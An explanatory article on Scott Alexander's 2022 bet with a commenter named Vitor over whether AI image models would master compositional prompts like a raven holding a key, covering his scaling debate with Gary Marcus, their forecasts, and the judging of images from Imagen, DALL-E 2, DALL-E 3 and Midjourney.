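# Scott Alexander's 2022 bet on AI image compositionality and his scaling debate with Gary Marcus

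## What Alexander, Vitor and Marcus disagreed about in June 2022

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter on his site, who wrote as Vitor, $100 that within three years an AI system would draw at least three of five intricate scenes exactly as described. They had been arguing about why text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written description (the prompt), so often put the right things in the wrong places. Alexander expected these errors to go away as the models improved, while Vitor thought they pointed to something the models lacked altogether. Alexander declared victory after three months, retracted the claim, and won in 2025.

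Alongside the bet, Alexander argued publicly with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus over the scaling hypothesis, the claim that models of broadly the same kind keep gaining abilities as their size, data and computing power grow.

Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex, and claimed no expertise in AI. Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University who has founded two AI companies and written several books on the mind. He wrote much of his criticism of language models with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university, and asked readers to split the credit or blame between them. Vitor took part only through his comments.

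### The raven without a key

OpenAI announced its image model DALL-E 2 in April 2022. Alexander was still on the waiting list, so he used a friend's access to try to design stained-glass windows, one for each of twelve "virtues of rationality". He described the attempt on Astral Codex Ten. Charles Darwin studying finches came out well in some of the tries. So did the astronomer Tycho Brahe, until Alexander also asked for Brahe's pet moose. DALL-E 2 then drew stained glass as an object in the picture instead of using it as the style. When Alexander changed the moose to a reindeer, DALL-E 2 drew Brahe in a red and white cap.

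The window for scholarship turned out worst. Alexander wanted Alexandra Elbakyan, who founded the free research-paper site Sci-Hub, in a library with the site's mascot, a raven with a key in its mouth. He got a Goth-looking young woman in a library with a window, and none of the ravens held a key. The bet later used a version of this scene, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander concluded that every object in a scene influenced every other, so that a medieval monk started to look like a man in a shaving advertisement when the prompt included a razor.

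The problem here is compositionality, which means building or understanding a whole from its parts and their relations. "A horse riding an astronaut" and "an astronaut riding a horse" contain the same words but mean different things. Marcus had used that pair shortly before, in *Horse rides astronaut*, to criticize Imagen, Google's rival to DALL-E 2. Imagen could draw an astronaut riding a horse beautifully, but when the order was reversed, all four sample pictures were wrong. Then a Google scientist, Behnam Neyshabur, found a wording that did produce a horse on top of an astronaut. Marcus concluded that since Imagen could draw the picture, the fault had to be in the step from sentence to image, and he inferred that this step was closer to keyword matching than to grammar. He admitted he was speculating, since Google had not let him try the model.

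Marcus had slightly more evidence about DALL-E 2. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) ran fourteen deliberately difficult prompts and looked at ten images for each. Five prompts produced at least one fully correct image, but no prompt produced ten. The model got one image in ten right for a red basketball with flowers on it in front of a blue one with a similar pattern, and none right for a stack involving a ball, a pyramid, a car and a toaster. Features that a prompt gave an object usually appeared somewhere in the picture, but sometimes on the wrong object, which is a failure of attribute binding. The same failure occurred in the bet's own scenes. Alexander recalled in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that the best pictures available in June 2022 put the lipstick on an astronaut instead of on a fox, as the prompt had specified.

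OpenAI's researchers knew about the problem. DALL-E 2 generates pictures from a numerical summary of the prompt, which it gets by way of CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with captions. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal, Nichol and colleagues (2022) suggested that this summary does not record which property goes with which object. An earlier OpenAI model, GLIDE, did better when asked for two cubes in two different colours. If they were right, part of the trouble came from one design choice, which would weaken both the view that these pictures showed a deep limit on such systems and the view that the systems only needed to be larger.

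DALL-E 2 had trouble with much more than colours and cubes. In October 2022, Leivada, Murphy and Marcus tested it on eight grammatical phenomena, including word order and negation, and found it unreliable (*DALL-E 2 Fails to Reliably Capture Common Syntactic Processes*).

### "AI-complete"

At the end of his stained-glass post, Alexander declined to call the errors inherent to AI art. He guessed that "a slightly better language model would solve most of them" and expected a few months of research to be enough.

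In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Vitor asked Alexander why he was so confident. Vitor thought the errors showed that DALL-E lacked a world model, an internal representation of things and how they behave, and he called this "the very heart of the issue". He saw the same weakness in language models, which he thought did well only when the request was vague enough for many outputs to count as good, as with poetry or fanciful stories. He also reminded Alexander of his 2020 forecast that models would have grown to 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) by then, which had not happened. Alexander answered that he had never meant it as a precise prediction.

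"Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me," Vitor wrote. Researchers call a task AI-complete when they believe that only a general intelligence about as capable as a person could do it. The term borrows from "NP-complete" in the theory of computation, where a fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Vitor was suggesting that a machine that could truly follow prompts like Alexander's would need to be able to do more or less everything else a person's mind can do. A model might get one raven right without truly solving the issue. When Alexander offered to bet on that single scene, Vitor questioned whether it reached the core of his worry and asked for several scenes instead.

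Alexander's reply in the thread went further than his post. He wrote that newer models had already solved almost all the flaws that people had called "AGI-complete" in GPT-3 (AGI being artificial general intelligence), and that "you really do just need scale". This was a stronger claim because a slightly better language model might come from a new idea rather than from more scale. The bet the two then made in the comments was about whether the images would be correct by a certain date, regardless of the method used.

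Marcus joined the debate after that. Boing Boing's *DALL-E is very good at designing stained glass windows* (2022) had linked to the original post by 4 June. Within days Alexander explained the wager in a second Astral Codex Ten post, *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, which took most of its evidence from Marcus's old criticisms of language models. Marcus answered a day later. Alexander responded with "Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling", which the SSC Podcast (2022) carried on 11 June, and Marcus replied again.

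### Running the old failures again

The evidence in "My Bet" concerned text. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are OpenAI language models that continue a passage a user gives them, and Marcus had published lists of continuations that no sensible person would write. The GPT-2 list appeared in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, a 2020 essay in The Gradient. The GPT-3 list appeared later that year in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article by Marcus and Davis in MIT Technology Review.

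Alexander reran nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and six that the original GPT-3 had failed, word for word, on the newest GPT-3. He also tried a similar prompt alongside each one, in case OpenAI had patched Marcus's examples by hand. In March, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), on a Columbia University statistics blog, had raised a similar suspicion. It pointed to OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors and inferred that they were cleaning up GPT-3's answers. Alexander found no sign of patching in his variants.

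One of the GPT-2 prompts describes two trophies on a table, adds another, and leaves the total blank. GPT-2 filled in five, while the newer model filled in three. In one of the GPT-3 prompts, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. The 2020 model wrote that the person drank it and continued, "You are now dead." The newer model wrote that the person took a sip to check whether the grape juice had spoiled the taste.

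By Alexander's count, the newer GPT-3 got between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed right, depending on how strictly one judged the answers, and 4.5 of the six that the earlier GPT-3 had failed. One debatable answer was "Spanish", which the model still gave to complete "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent". Alexander thought this reasonable, because Americans who grew up speaking English do not usually boast to each other of being fluent in it, and when he reworded the prompt as an explicit reasoning problem, the model answered "English". Marcus and Davis had objected to this kind of rewording in 2020, arguing that with enough attempts one can often find a prompt that works, but nobody knows in advance which one it will be. Alexander's rewording shows that the newer model could connect Trenton with English, but not that a user could rely on it to do so.

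Davis had a more basic objection, which Marcus passed on in his first reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*. Alexander had tested only prompts that the old model got wrong, so his test could not reveal any that the new model had got worse at. Davis and Marcus then reran the whole 2020 collection of about 80 prompts. On 7 June they reported in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) that, by their grading, the success rate had risen from 45% to 50%. The new model had fixed some of the old failures but also failed some prompts that the old one had got right. In one of these, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 correctly said in 2020 that seven frogs were left on the log, but in 2022 it said five.

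Alexander's six GPT-3 prompts were also in the larger set. He scored the answers 4.5 out of six, while Davis and Marcus counted three successes, one flawed answer and two failures. Part of the gap comes from grading, since Alexander gave half a point to an answer in which a lawyer wears a bathing suit to court and they gave none. Part is luck, because the models' output is partly random. If the newer model passed half of all such prompts, and the ones the old model had failed were no harder than the rest, it would get four or more out of six about one time in three. However, Davis and Marcus were grading a model they had criticised for years, and they also agreed that the 2022 version gave bizarre answers much less often. The safest reading is that GPT-3 had improved, but by less than Alexander's test on six hand-picked failures suggests.

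The samples were small partly because Marcus and Davis lacked direct access to the models. OpenAI had put off their requests for GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the 157 original tests for them (Marcus and Davis, 2020, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, their co-author on the DALL-E 2 paper, shared his access to that model, and they stopped at fourteen prompts so as not to impose. Google never answered Marcus about Imagen. Marcus wrote that so few trials can support at most "a pretty good hunch", and that any single example might not hold up. Alexander, who had been given access by OpenAI, said the refusal boggled him.

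### Alexander's case for scale

Alexander based his prediction on a pattern he had seen more than once. Someone releases an impressive model, and a critic, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks it fails and says they require real intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. Alexander expected this to happen again, and predicted that a DALL-E 3 which was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" would fix DALL-E 2's mistakes. He granted that GPTs might lack some essential kind of intelligence, but argued that Marcus's examples didn't show this, because the next model kept getting them right.

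This is induction from two or three cases, and Alexander presented it as no more than that. His second post, on Astral Codex Ten, tried to explain why the pattern should continue. GPT-2 had roughly a billion parameters and GPT-3 roughly a hundred billion, and GPT-3 reasoned noticeably better. For the human brain he gave a figure of 100 trillion, which he called the "irresponsible answer". By that count, he argued, a system 100,000 times smaller than a brain could sort of reason and one only 1,000 times smaller could reason better, yet Marcus was concluding that nothing of the kind would ever match a brain. He asked why, if GPT-2 could solve 20% of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 could solve 40%, some later GPT should not solve 100%.

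Those two points don't rule out the curve flattening. Vitor and Marcus both had a reason to expect that it would, because the AI lacked a world model. Alexander replied that he doubted people have world models in the sense required. He thought the brain begins by predicting simple patterns and then builds deeper patterns on top of those, and that what we call a world model is one of the deepest layers. If he was right, a big enough network with enough data might develop one without anybody designing it.

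Alexander's evidence was suggestive at best. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. (Those figures fit scores of 11 and 9.5 on the fifteen re-tested prompts, a difference of one and a half answers.) A five-year-old has all the parts of an adult brain but still fails questions that adults find easy. He also cited the Soviet psychologist Luria, who gave Uzbek peasants simple syllogisms about bears in the snow and found that they would not reason about places they had not seen. He added that when one region of the brain dies, another can often take over its work, and that the few million years between chimpanzees and humans seem too short for evolution to produce a new brain architecture, though long enough to enlarge an old one. He put himself "close to 50-50" on whether the theory was true.

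And if language models never do come to think as people do, he added, they might turn out to be powerful or dangerous anyway.

### Marcus's case for trying something else

Marcus accepted most of Alexander's scorecard but denied that it mattered much. He thought whole types of failure had to disappear. The 2020 article had sorted GPT-3's mistakes into types, including physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and he asked whether anyone would seriously claim that a newer model had solved any of them. He argued that newer models had been trained on more text, containing more of the word sequences people use, so they were likelier to get any given prompt right without representing juice, doorways or who is holding the rope. OpenAI, which kept its training data secret, might even have added his published examples to it. He concluded that a model without a representation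 of the world would keep failing in unpredictable places, which made it untrustworthy even when its average score was rising.

His second reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, discussed what the failures were evidence of. Marcus quoted Alexander as writing that, in Marcus's view, GPT's failures "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end. (Alexander's post now reads "provide evidence".) Marcus protested that he had never claimed to prove anything. His argument was about where to spend money. He said developers had given scaling a bigger budget than almost any project in the history of science, and the resulting systems still lost count of trophies. He called this "evidence (not proof)" that the field should seriously consider alternatives. He favoured neurosymbolic systems, which join a neural network to explicit rules or symbols.

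Marcus could also point to BIG-bench, a new test of large language models by 442 authors. It found that larger models did better on many tasks but not on others. BIG-bench concluded that some of the remaining problems "will require new approaches, rather than scale alone". This supported Marcus better than any list of mistakes, because it measured many abilities across models of different sizes, but it could not show how models larger than any yet built would perform.

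Marcus quickly dismissed the examples of the five-year-old and the peasants. He noted that people are bad at arithmetic too, but nobody would announce an artificial general intelligence because a machine got its sums wrong. That is a fair reply if the question is what we should want from AI. It is a weaker reply to Alexander, who was using the child to ask whether a mind that fails such questions must lack a world model.

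### How much they agreed on

Alexander wrote in his first post that he had not shown Marcus to be wrong. He noted that someone could teach ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, not to say hello in the middle of a conversation, and it would still have nothing like human intelligence. When Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could break GPT-4 within a day, Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and that large language models still had some way to go. He also acknowledged that he might be right that a new approach was needed but wrong about which one. Both men thought it more likely than not that the path to general intelligence would include a paradigm shift, as the odds they later offered each other imply.

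Marcus and Alexander still disagreed about how to read the evidence so far. Marcus thought the failures of very large, expensive models already counted against scaling. Alexander thought that models which improved with every increase in size were, if anything, evidence for it. A better GPT would not have settled this. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who had worked on Marcus's dissertation with him, addressed Alexander's prediction in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters...*. He doubted that each new GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before. Even if it did, he argued, this would not show that human language works as a GPT does, or that the models were approaching general intelligence.

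Marcus had made no forecast about pictures that a correctly drawn raven would refute. In his second post, Alexander said he did not think Marcus particularly wanted to deny that the next version of DALL-E would fix particular small mistakes. Vitor did want to deny it, and had bet $100 on his position.

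## How the disagreement was turned into bets

Marcus was also willing to bet. He had already offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that there would be no artificial general intelligence by 2029. Musk did not reply, and within hours colleagues who agreed with Marcus had raised the offer to $500,000, as Marcus recalled in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* (2022). In June 2022 he offered Alexander a bet too, but the two had trouble finding a claim they disagreed about.

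### The GPT-4 offer

Marcus proposed a bet in his first reply, with "terms to be negotiated". He bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4 when it came out, and if GPT-4 was basically GPT-3's architecture with more data, they would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day.

Alexander declined, since he expected the same result, and Marcus then called it a "sucker bet" that Alexander had been wise to refuse.

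The offer didn't specify a failure rate. If Marcus and Davis had tried 500 prompts in their day of testing, a model that got 98% of them right would have given them ten failures, which might well count as "lots". Marcus could therefore have won even if GPT-4 had improved enormously on GPT-3. He more or less acknowledged this, writing that they might find fewer howlers per attempt and might need three paragraphs to break GPT-4 instead of one. The condition about architecture would also have been hard to check, since OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret when it released the model in March 2023.

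Alexander later put a sharper version of the question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts. The market, *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to make egregious errors?*, resolves to yes if Marcus, or someone in his role, can find three extremely obvious questions that an average teenager could answer and a leading chatbot gets wrong at least half the time. In October 2025 the market put the chance at 43%. Traders also disagreed about the wording, which excludes "bizarre hacking-like tricks". One asked whether it would be a trick to ask for the last letter of "solidGoldMagikarp", which anyone who can read could answer, but which some models handle badly because of how they split up text. Another trader opened a copy of the market without the exclusion.

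### Alexander's five forecasts

Alexander published five forecasts on Astral Codex Ten, each with a probability, instead of taking the GPT-4 bet. Marcus agreed with one, objected to the wording of two and accepted two as bets.

| | Forecast | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning will be significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's own admission | 97% | Basically agreed |
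| 2 | Before 2030, such a model will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old | 66% | Too vague |
| 3 | The first system most people accept as AGI will descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Too vague |
| 4 | Forecast 3 will hold, and without a paradigm shift centred on people deliberately adding neurosymbolic systems | 66% | 20%, accepted |
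| 5 | There will be no further paradigm shift at all, beyond the minimum needed to handle more than short text | 40% | 10%, accepted |

Marcus had put his figures the other way round, giving a 90% chance that AI needs a paradigm shift and an 80% chance that it needs symbol manipulation as one component. He compared the 80% with 34% for Alexander, which he got by subtracting forecast 4 from 100%. But forecast 4 includes forecast 3, so the 34% also covers the 10% chance Alexander gave to AGI not descending from GPT-3's kind of deep learning. Alexander gave a 24% chance to a neurosymbolic shift within that line of descent, so the two may have disagreed slightly more than Marcus thought.

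Marcus's complaints about wording were fair. In forecast 2, "based on deep learning" excluded almost nothing, because it could describe a hybrid in which deep learning was one of a dozen mechanisms. In forecast 3, "descendant" was ambiguous. Marcus imagined an AGI that was half language model and half CYC, a long-running project to write down common sense as logical rules. Alexander's side could call that system a descendant of GPT-3, while Marcus could call it a victory for neurosymbolic AI.

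"Paradigm shift" was hardly more precise, but Marcus tried to define it. He borrowed an approach from Miceli-Barone, a researcher at Edinburgh, who described the current methods and counted anything outside them as a shift. Marcus thought it should count if developers made the language model one component of a larger system, with a memory that could store and retrieve symbolic propositions. Alexander exempted sensors, actuators (parts that let a machine act) and larger attention windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Neither Marcus's definition nor Alexander's exemption clearly covers a language model that keeps notes in files and runs programs it has written.

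Marcus wrote "Challenge accepted" about forecasts 4 and 5. In *Open Thread 228*, Alexander compared their percentages but named no stakes. He noted that Marcus had tweeted about him 23 times in six days, took this as a sign to stop, and said he would do so immediately. The two do not seem to have agreed on a sum since.

They could easily have found odds that suited both. If Marcus had put up $75 against Alexander's $25 on forecast 5, each would have expected to gain $15 on average, because Alexander put the probability at 40% and Marcus put it at 10%. But they had no judge, no agreed test for AGI and no date. Neither would have owed anything until AGI arrived, and then they would have had to agree on how it worked.

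Marcus offered one more test after Scott Aaronson asked for tasks that GPT-10 would still fail if nobody added new ideas. He promised to post a YouTube video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters' motives and say when to laugh. He specified the tasks and the method but again set no date. Marcus later reused the film task in a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. That bet has agreed stakes, ten tasks, a panel of judges and a deadline at the end of 2027. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so the bet would not depend on progress in robot hardware.

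By December 2026, Alexander's first forecast has come true in substance, since language models are far better than the GPT-3 of 2022. Marcus had also expected at least some of that improvement. The second forecast runs until the end of 2029. Leading models almost certainly beat a ten-year-old on this kind of question, but "few or no embarrassing errors" is a stricter standard, and Manifold traders were almost evenly split on a related question a year ago.

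The other three forecasts can't be settled until most people agree that AGI exists. The leading systems still descend from the deep learning behind GPT-3, which favours forecast 3. Forecasts 4 and 5 are harder to judge. *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, the World Science Festival's announcement of a conversation with Marcus, describes the "just scale it" hypothesis as "quietly being abandoned". Developers now train models to reason at length and connect them to tools such as code interpreters. Marcus could call that a change of approach, while Alexander could call it the same approach with additions.

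### From one raven to five scenes

Vitor and Alexander had already settled their own terms in the comments under the stained-glass post. Vitor had asked for ideas on how to turn their disagreement into a test whose outcome others could check. Alexander offered to bet $100, or another amount if Vitor preferred, that an AI would draw the woman in the library with the raven and its key before 2025. He had said a few months might be enough, and he took Vitor to be saying it would take until AGI, so he picked a date in between.

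Vitor asked for a day or two to think, then replied "you're on", provided that Alexander had to get three out of five prompts of similar complexity. He wanted the prompts to cover different domains and combine concepts in different ways, for example with two objects that each had two relevant properties and also interacted. Success on three scenes with different structures would be better evidence of a general ability than a single correct image of a raven, which could be luck.

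Alexander wrote five prompts, each a single phrase such as "Pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball". The table lists the parts of each prompt as he intended them.

| Style | Person and setting | Second thing | Its detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass | Woman, library | Raven on the woman's shoulder | Key in the raven's mouth |
| Oil painting | Man, factory | Cat the man is looking at | Top hat on the cat |
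| Digital art | Child, desert | Llama the child is riding | Bell on the llama's tail |
| 3D render | Astronaut, space | Fox the astronaut is holding | Lipstick on the fox |
| Pixel art | Farmer, cathedral | Basketball the farmer is holding | Red colour |

The prompts vary more in subject than in structure. Each describes a person in a setting, something the person holds, rides, looks at or carries, and a detail that belongs to that thing. None has two objects with two properties each. Vitor accepted the prompts even though a model that learned to attach the key, hat, bell, lipstick or colour to the nearest noun would have overcome most of their difficulty.

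The test would take place on 1 June 2025, using whichever image model Alexander judged the best at the time. Either man could run it himself or persuade someone with access to help. They would generate ten images for each prompt, as DALL-E 2 did. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images showed the scene "correct in every particular". Otherwise Vitor would win. The loser would pay $100, and Alexander would announce the result on his blog, win or lose.

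If they disagreed, the judge would be Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had argued for the scaling hypothesis in 2020. If Gwern declined, they would ask someone called Cassander, and if Cassander also declined, they would "figure something else out". If neither man could get access to the best model, they would look at the developer's public demonstrations, which Alexander assumed would be rigged, and try to agree on whether one man was obviously right. If they couldn't agree, neither would pay.

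Surge AI, a data-labelling company that later assessed some of the images, wrote in 2022 that Alexander stood to win $3,000. It gave no reason for the figure, and nothing in the terms supports it. Surge may not have known the stakes, because the post it was responding to, Alexander's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, quoted the terms without the sentence about payment. Alexander's 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten restored that sentence and ended by telling Vitor that he owed Alexander $100.

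The even stakes imply only that each man thought he was more likely than not to win. Alexander gave Marcus five probabilities, but he gave no comparable one for this bet.

### How hard was three out of five?

Let *p* be the chance that any one image is completely correct. A prompt fails only if all ten images fail, so it passes with probability *q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. If the five prompts are equally hard and independent of each other, Alexander's chance of passing at least three is

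10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵.

The last column below shows what his chance would have been with only one image per prompt.

| Images fully correct (*p*) | Chance a prompt passes (*q*) | Alexander wins | Wins with one image per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 7% | 52% | 53% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |

With ten images per prompt, a model that got one image in fifteen right would have given Alexander an even chance. With one image per prompt, it would have needed to get half of them right. Marcus objected that no school pupil gets ten tries at every exam question. Vitor wrote in September 2022 that he had been too lenient in asking for only one correct image, though he let the terms stand. Allowing ten tries is a reasonable way to test whether a patient user can get the picture they want, since users normally generate several images and keep the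 best, but it is a poor way to test whether the model reliably understands the sentence.

The requirement that an image be "correct in every particular", however, made the bet harder for Alexander to win. The raven prompt has about seven particulars: the stained glass, the woman, the library, the raven, its place on her shoulder, the key, and the key's place in the raven's mouth. If a model gets each one right half the time, independently, fewer than 1% of its images will be completely correct. At 70% each, about 8% will be. If all five prompts worked this way, this fairly modest improvement in drawing single details would raise Alexander's chance of winning from 0.4% to 64%.

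The prompts were not equally hard. Suppose a model had a 20% success rate on three of them and no chance on the other two, for an average of 12%. Alexander would then win 71% of the time, compared with 86% if the success rate were 12% on all five. The images were not independent either. A model that misreads a prompt will probably misread it in most of the ten images, so ten images may give no better chance of success than two or three independent ones. The formula also assumes a perfect judge. If a judge wrongly passed one image in fifty, a model that never drew a correct scene would still win about 5% of the time.

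### What the terms left out

A commenter on the original thread noticed that some of the prompts were ambiguous. In "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat", the man could be the one wearing the hat. In two other prompts, the astronaut could be wearing the lipstick and the child could have the tail with the bell on it. The commenter asked whether the model would get credit for such pictures or had to choose the reading that made more sense given how the world works. Men wear top hats more often than cats do, so a good world model might lead to the wrong answer for that prompt. Alexander clearly meant the cat, but he did not reword the prompt. The ambiguity mattered because a model that ignored word order altogether would tend to draw a man in a top hat near a cat.

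The terms did not specify how red the basketball had to be. A red basketball makes a good test because most are orange, but the two colours shade into each other, and Gwern had to consider this in 2025. "Farmer" is similarly ambiguous, because a farmer standing in a cathedral has no field or tractor to identify him.

They also did not specify whether anyone could change the prompts. Google's Imagen would not draw people, so in September 2022 Alexander replaced the people in the prompts with robots. He wrote in 2025 that he and Vitor had agreed to this, but in 2022 he called it a demand that was not in the original bet. Some later image systems raised the same question less visibly, because they pass the user's prompt to a language model that rewrites it before drawing starts.

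There was also no rule about claiming an early win. Alexander's first offer covered any time before 2025, while the final terms set the test for a single day. A model that gets 2% of images right has about a 5% chance of passing on a given day, but if someone ran a fresh test every three months for three years, the chance of at least one pass would be about 43%. Trying several models and reporting the best one has the same effect. The terms let Alexander choose the model but did not say whether he could run the prompts through all the candidates first.

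Finally, the bet had no held-out prompts, which are kept unpublished until the test so that developers can't train a model on them. Alexander posted all five prompts on a widely read site three years before the deadline. Gwern could have kept a second set private and used it on the day of the test. Alexander had taken a similar precaution when he reran Marcus's old GPT prompts, trying a new variant alongside each one, but he and Vitor didn't include any such precaution in the bet.

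## How the images were judged from 2022 to 2025

Between September 2022 and June 2025, eight image models attempted the five prompts. Alexander needed three correct scenes to win.

| Date | Model | Judge | Score | Disputed or close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3/5 | Llama's bell, robot farmer |
| September 2022 | Parti | Alexander | 2/5 | A third scene, correct in the 11th image |
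| September 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0/5 | Farmer outside the cathedral |
| September 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Alexander | 0/5 | None reported |
| Later in 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1/5 | Llama's bell |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2/5 | Astronaut and fox |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | Surge AI | 0/5 | None |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | The user who ran it | 4/5 | Fox's lipstick |
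| 2025, same images | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3/5 | Fox's lipstick |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing | 5/5 | Stained glass, factory, fox's face, colour of the ball |

### Victory after three months

Alexander had no access to Google's models, so he asked around until a Google employee got permission to run his prompts. In September 2022 he announced that Imagen had drawn the cat, the llama and the basketball correctly, which was enough to win. Parti, another Google model, got two scenes right within the ten images allowed and a third in the eleventh. DALL-E 2 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion got none. DALL-E 2 had drawn a farmer in front of a cathedral instead of inside it, which Alexander refused to count.

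Alexander judged Imagen more leniently. Because it would not draw people, he had asked for robots instead, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as the farmer. He argued that asking for a robot had made the scene harder, and that Imagen would have drawn an ordinary farmer just as well. He may have been right, but nobody had seen it do so. He also noted that Google had announced Imagen in May, so a winning model had probably existed before he made the bet.

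Many readers of Astral Codex Ten were unconvinced. Several could not find a farmer. One guessed that the llama's "bell" was a small pyramid near its rear. Another noticed that the llama was partly robotic, and said that in Vitor's place he would have accepted the basketball scene but not the llama.

Other readers suspected that the switch to robots had made some prompts easier, including the cat prompt, which produced the most convincing of Imagen's three scenes. Pictures of men in top hats are much more common than pictures of robots in them, so a model that follows familiar associations is less likely to move the hat from the cat to a robot than to a man. But when Surge later gave DALL-E 2 the same robot wording, one rater's comments suggest that it still put top hats on the robots, so the change of wording can't fully explain why Imagen got the cat right.

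Marcus asked in the title of his reply whether Google had "snookered" Alexander. Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 242* that Google had run the prompts exactly as he asked, and that any fault was his. Google had sent ten images per prompt, of which he had published four. He wrote that the other six made little difference, and he stood by his claim that the images were "some evidence" for scaling.

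### What Surge's raters saw

Edwin Chen, who runs Surge AI, then had its raters check the Imagen pictures. Surge sells this kind of evaluation, so the exercise was partly advertising, but the company said it was optimistic about AI and expected models to pass soon. Surge seems to have used the pictures on the blog, because it said Alexander might have sharper versions that showed the fox's lipstick.

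Surge first showed raters the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. None of the guesses it published mentioned lipstick, a farmer or a cathedral. Raters said the llama's bell was around its neck or on its snout. They saw the raven on the robot's head, and took the supposed key for a cane, an umbrella or a doughnut. Several said the fox was standing on the astronaut's hand, not held in it. Surge's writer admitted missing this, and thought people who expected a held fox could easily overlook it. Alexander had judged the pictures with the prompts in mind, so he could have made the same mistake.

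Guessing has the opposite fault, because people don't describe everything they see. The published guesses for the cat picture mentioned neither a factory nor the robot looking at the cat, and one rater thought the two were on a talent-show stage, so a judge who relied on the guesses alone might have rejected that picture too. But when Surge AI gave ten raters the prompts along with the images and asked whether each image was accurate, nine accepted one of the cat pictures, and seven accepted each of two others.

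The ten raters split evenly on the llama scene. The best picture had a globe on the llama's rear. Of the five raters who rejected it, some didn't think the globe was a bell, some weren't sure whether it was attached to the llama or held by the robot, and some thought the rider looked more like a teenager than a child. The raven, fox and farmer scenes all failed.

The terms of the bet did not say how a panel should vote, but Imagen fell short of three prompts under each of three possible rules. It passed one by simple majority, two if a tie counted as a pass, and none if "correct in every particular" required all ten raters to agree. Even the best cat picture had one dissenter, who did not think it looked like an oil painting or showed much of a factory.

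Surge also asked its raters to draw the robot farmer in a cathedral themselves, to show what a picture that met the prompt might look like. It then generated DALL-E 2 images from the same robot prompts, and twenty raters compared them with Imagen's on a five-point scale without being told which model had made which. The raters preferred Imagen for the raven and the llama, and DALL-E 2 for the fox. They slightly preferred DALL-E 2 for the farmer and Imagen for the cat, although they disagreed a good deal about who was supposed to wear the hat in the cat prompt.

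The farmer result was awkward for Alexander, who had passed Imagen on that prompt and failed DALL-E 2. It suggests that the gap between the two models was smaller than his scores of 3/5 for Imagen and 0/5 for DALL-E 2 implied. It does not prove him wrong, because DALL-E 2 was now drawing robots as well, some raters preferred it for its pixel art, and this kind of comparison produces a winner even when both pictures fail.

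Surge concluded that the bet was still on, and Alexander withdrew his claim in an open thread. *Edwin Chen*, a page in Scene Wiki's index to the blog, quotes his retraction. He wrote that most people thought one or two of the prompts matched, not three, apologized to "Vitor and others," and said he was adding the claim to his list of mistakes.

### Eleven good images and a loss

Alexander's prediction contest for 2023 included a question on whether any AI would win the bet by the end of that year. To settle it, Surge collected ten images per prompt from both DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, and five raters judged each image. Chen (2024) published the results on 8 January 2024 in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, crediting DALL-E 3 with two of the five scenes and Midjourney with none.

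None of Midjourney's fifty images was correct. It merged the astronaut with the fox in most of its fox pictures, and in one farmer picture it drew the sun as a basketball. DALL-E 3 could draw people, so the raters now judged the prompts as Alexander had written them, with a man instead of a robot in the cat scene. Nine of its ten cat pictures passed. Two of the farmer pictures passed, and most of the others failed because the ball looked orange. None of its llama, raven or fox pictures passed. It never put the bell near the llama's tail or the key anywhere on the raven.

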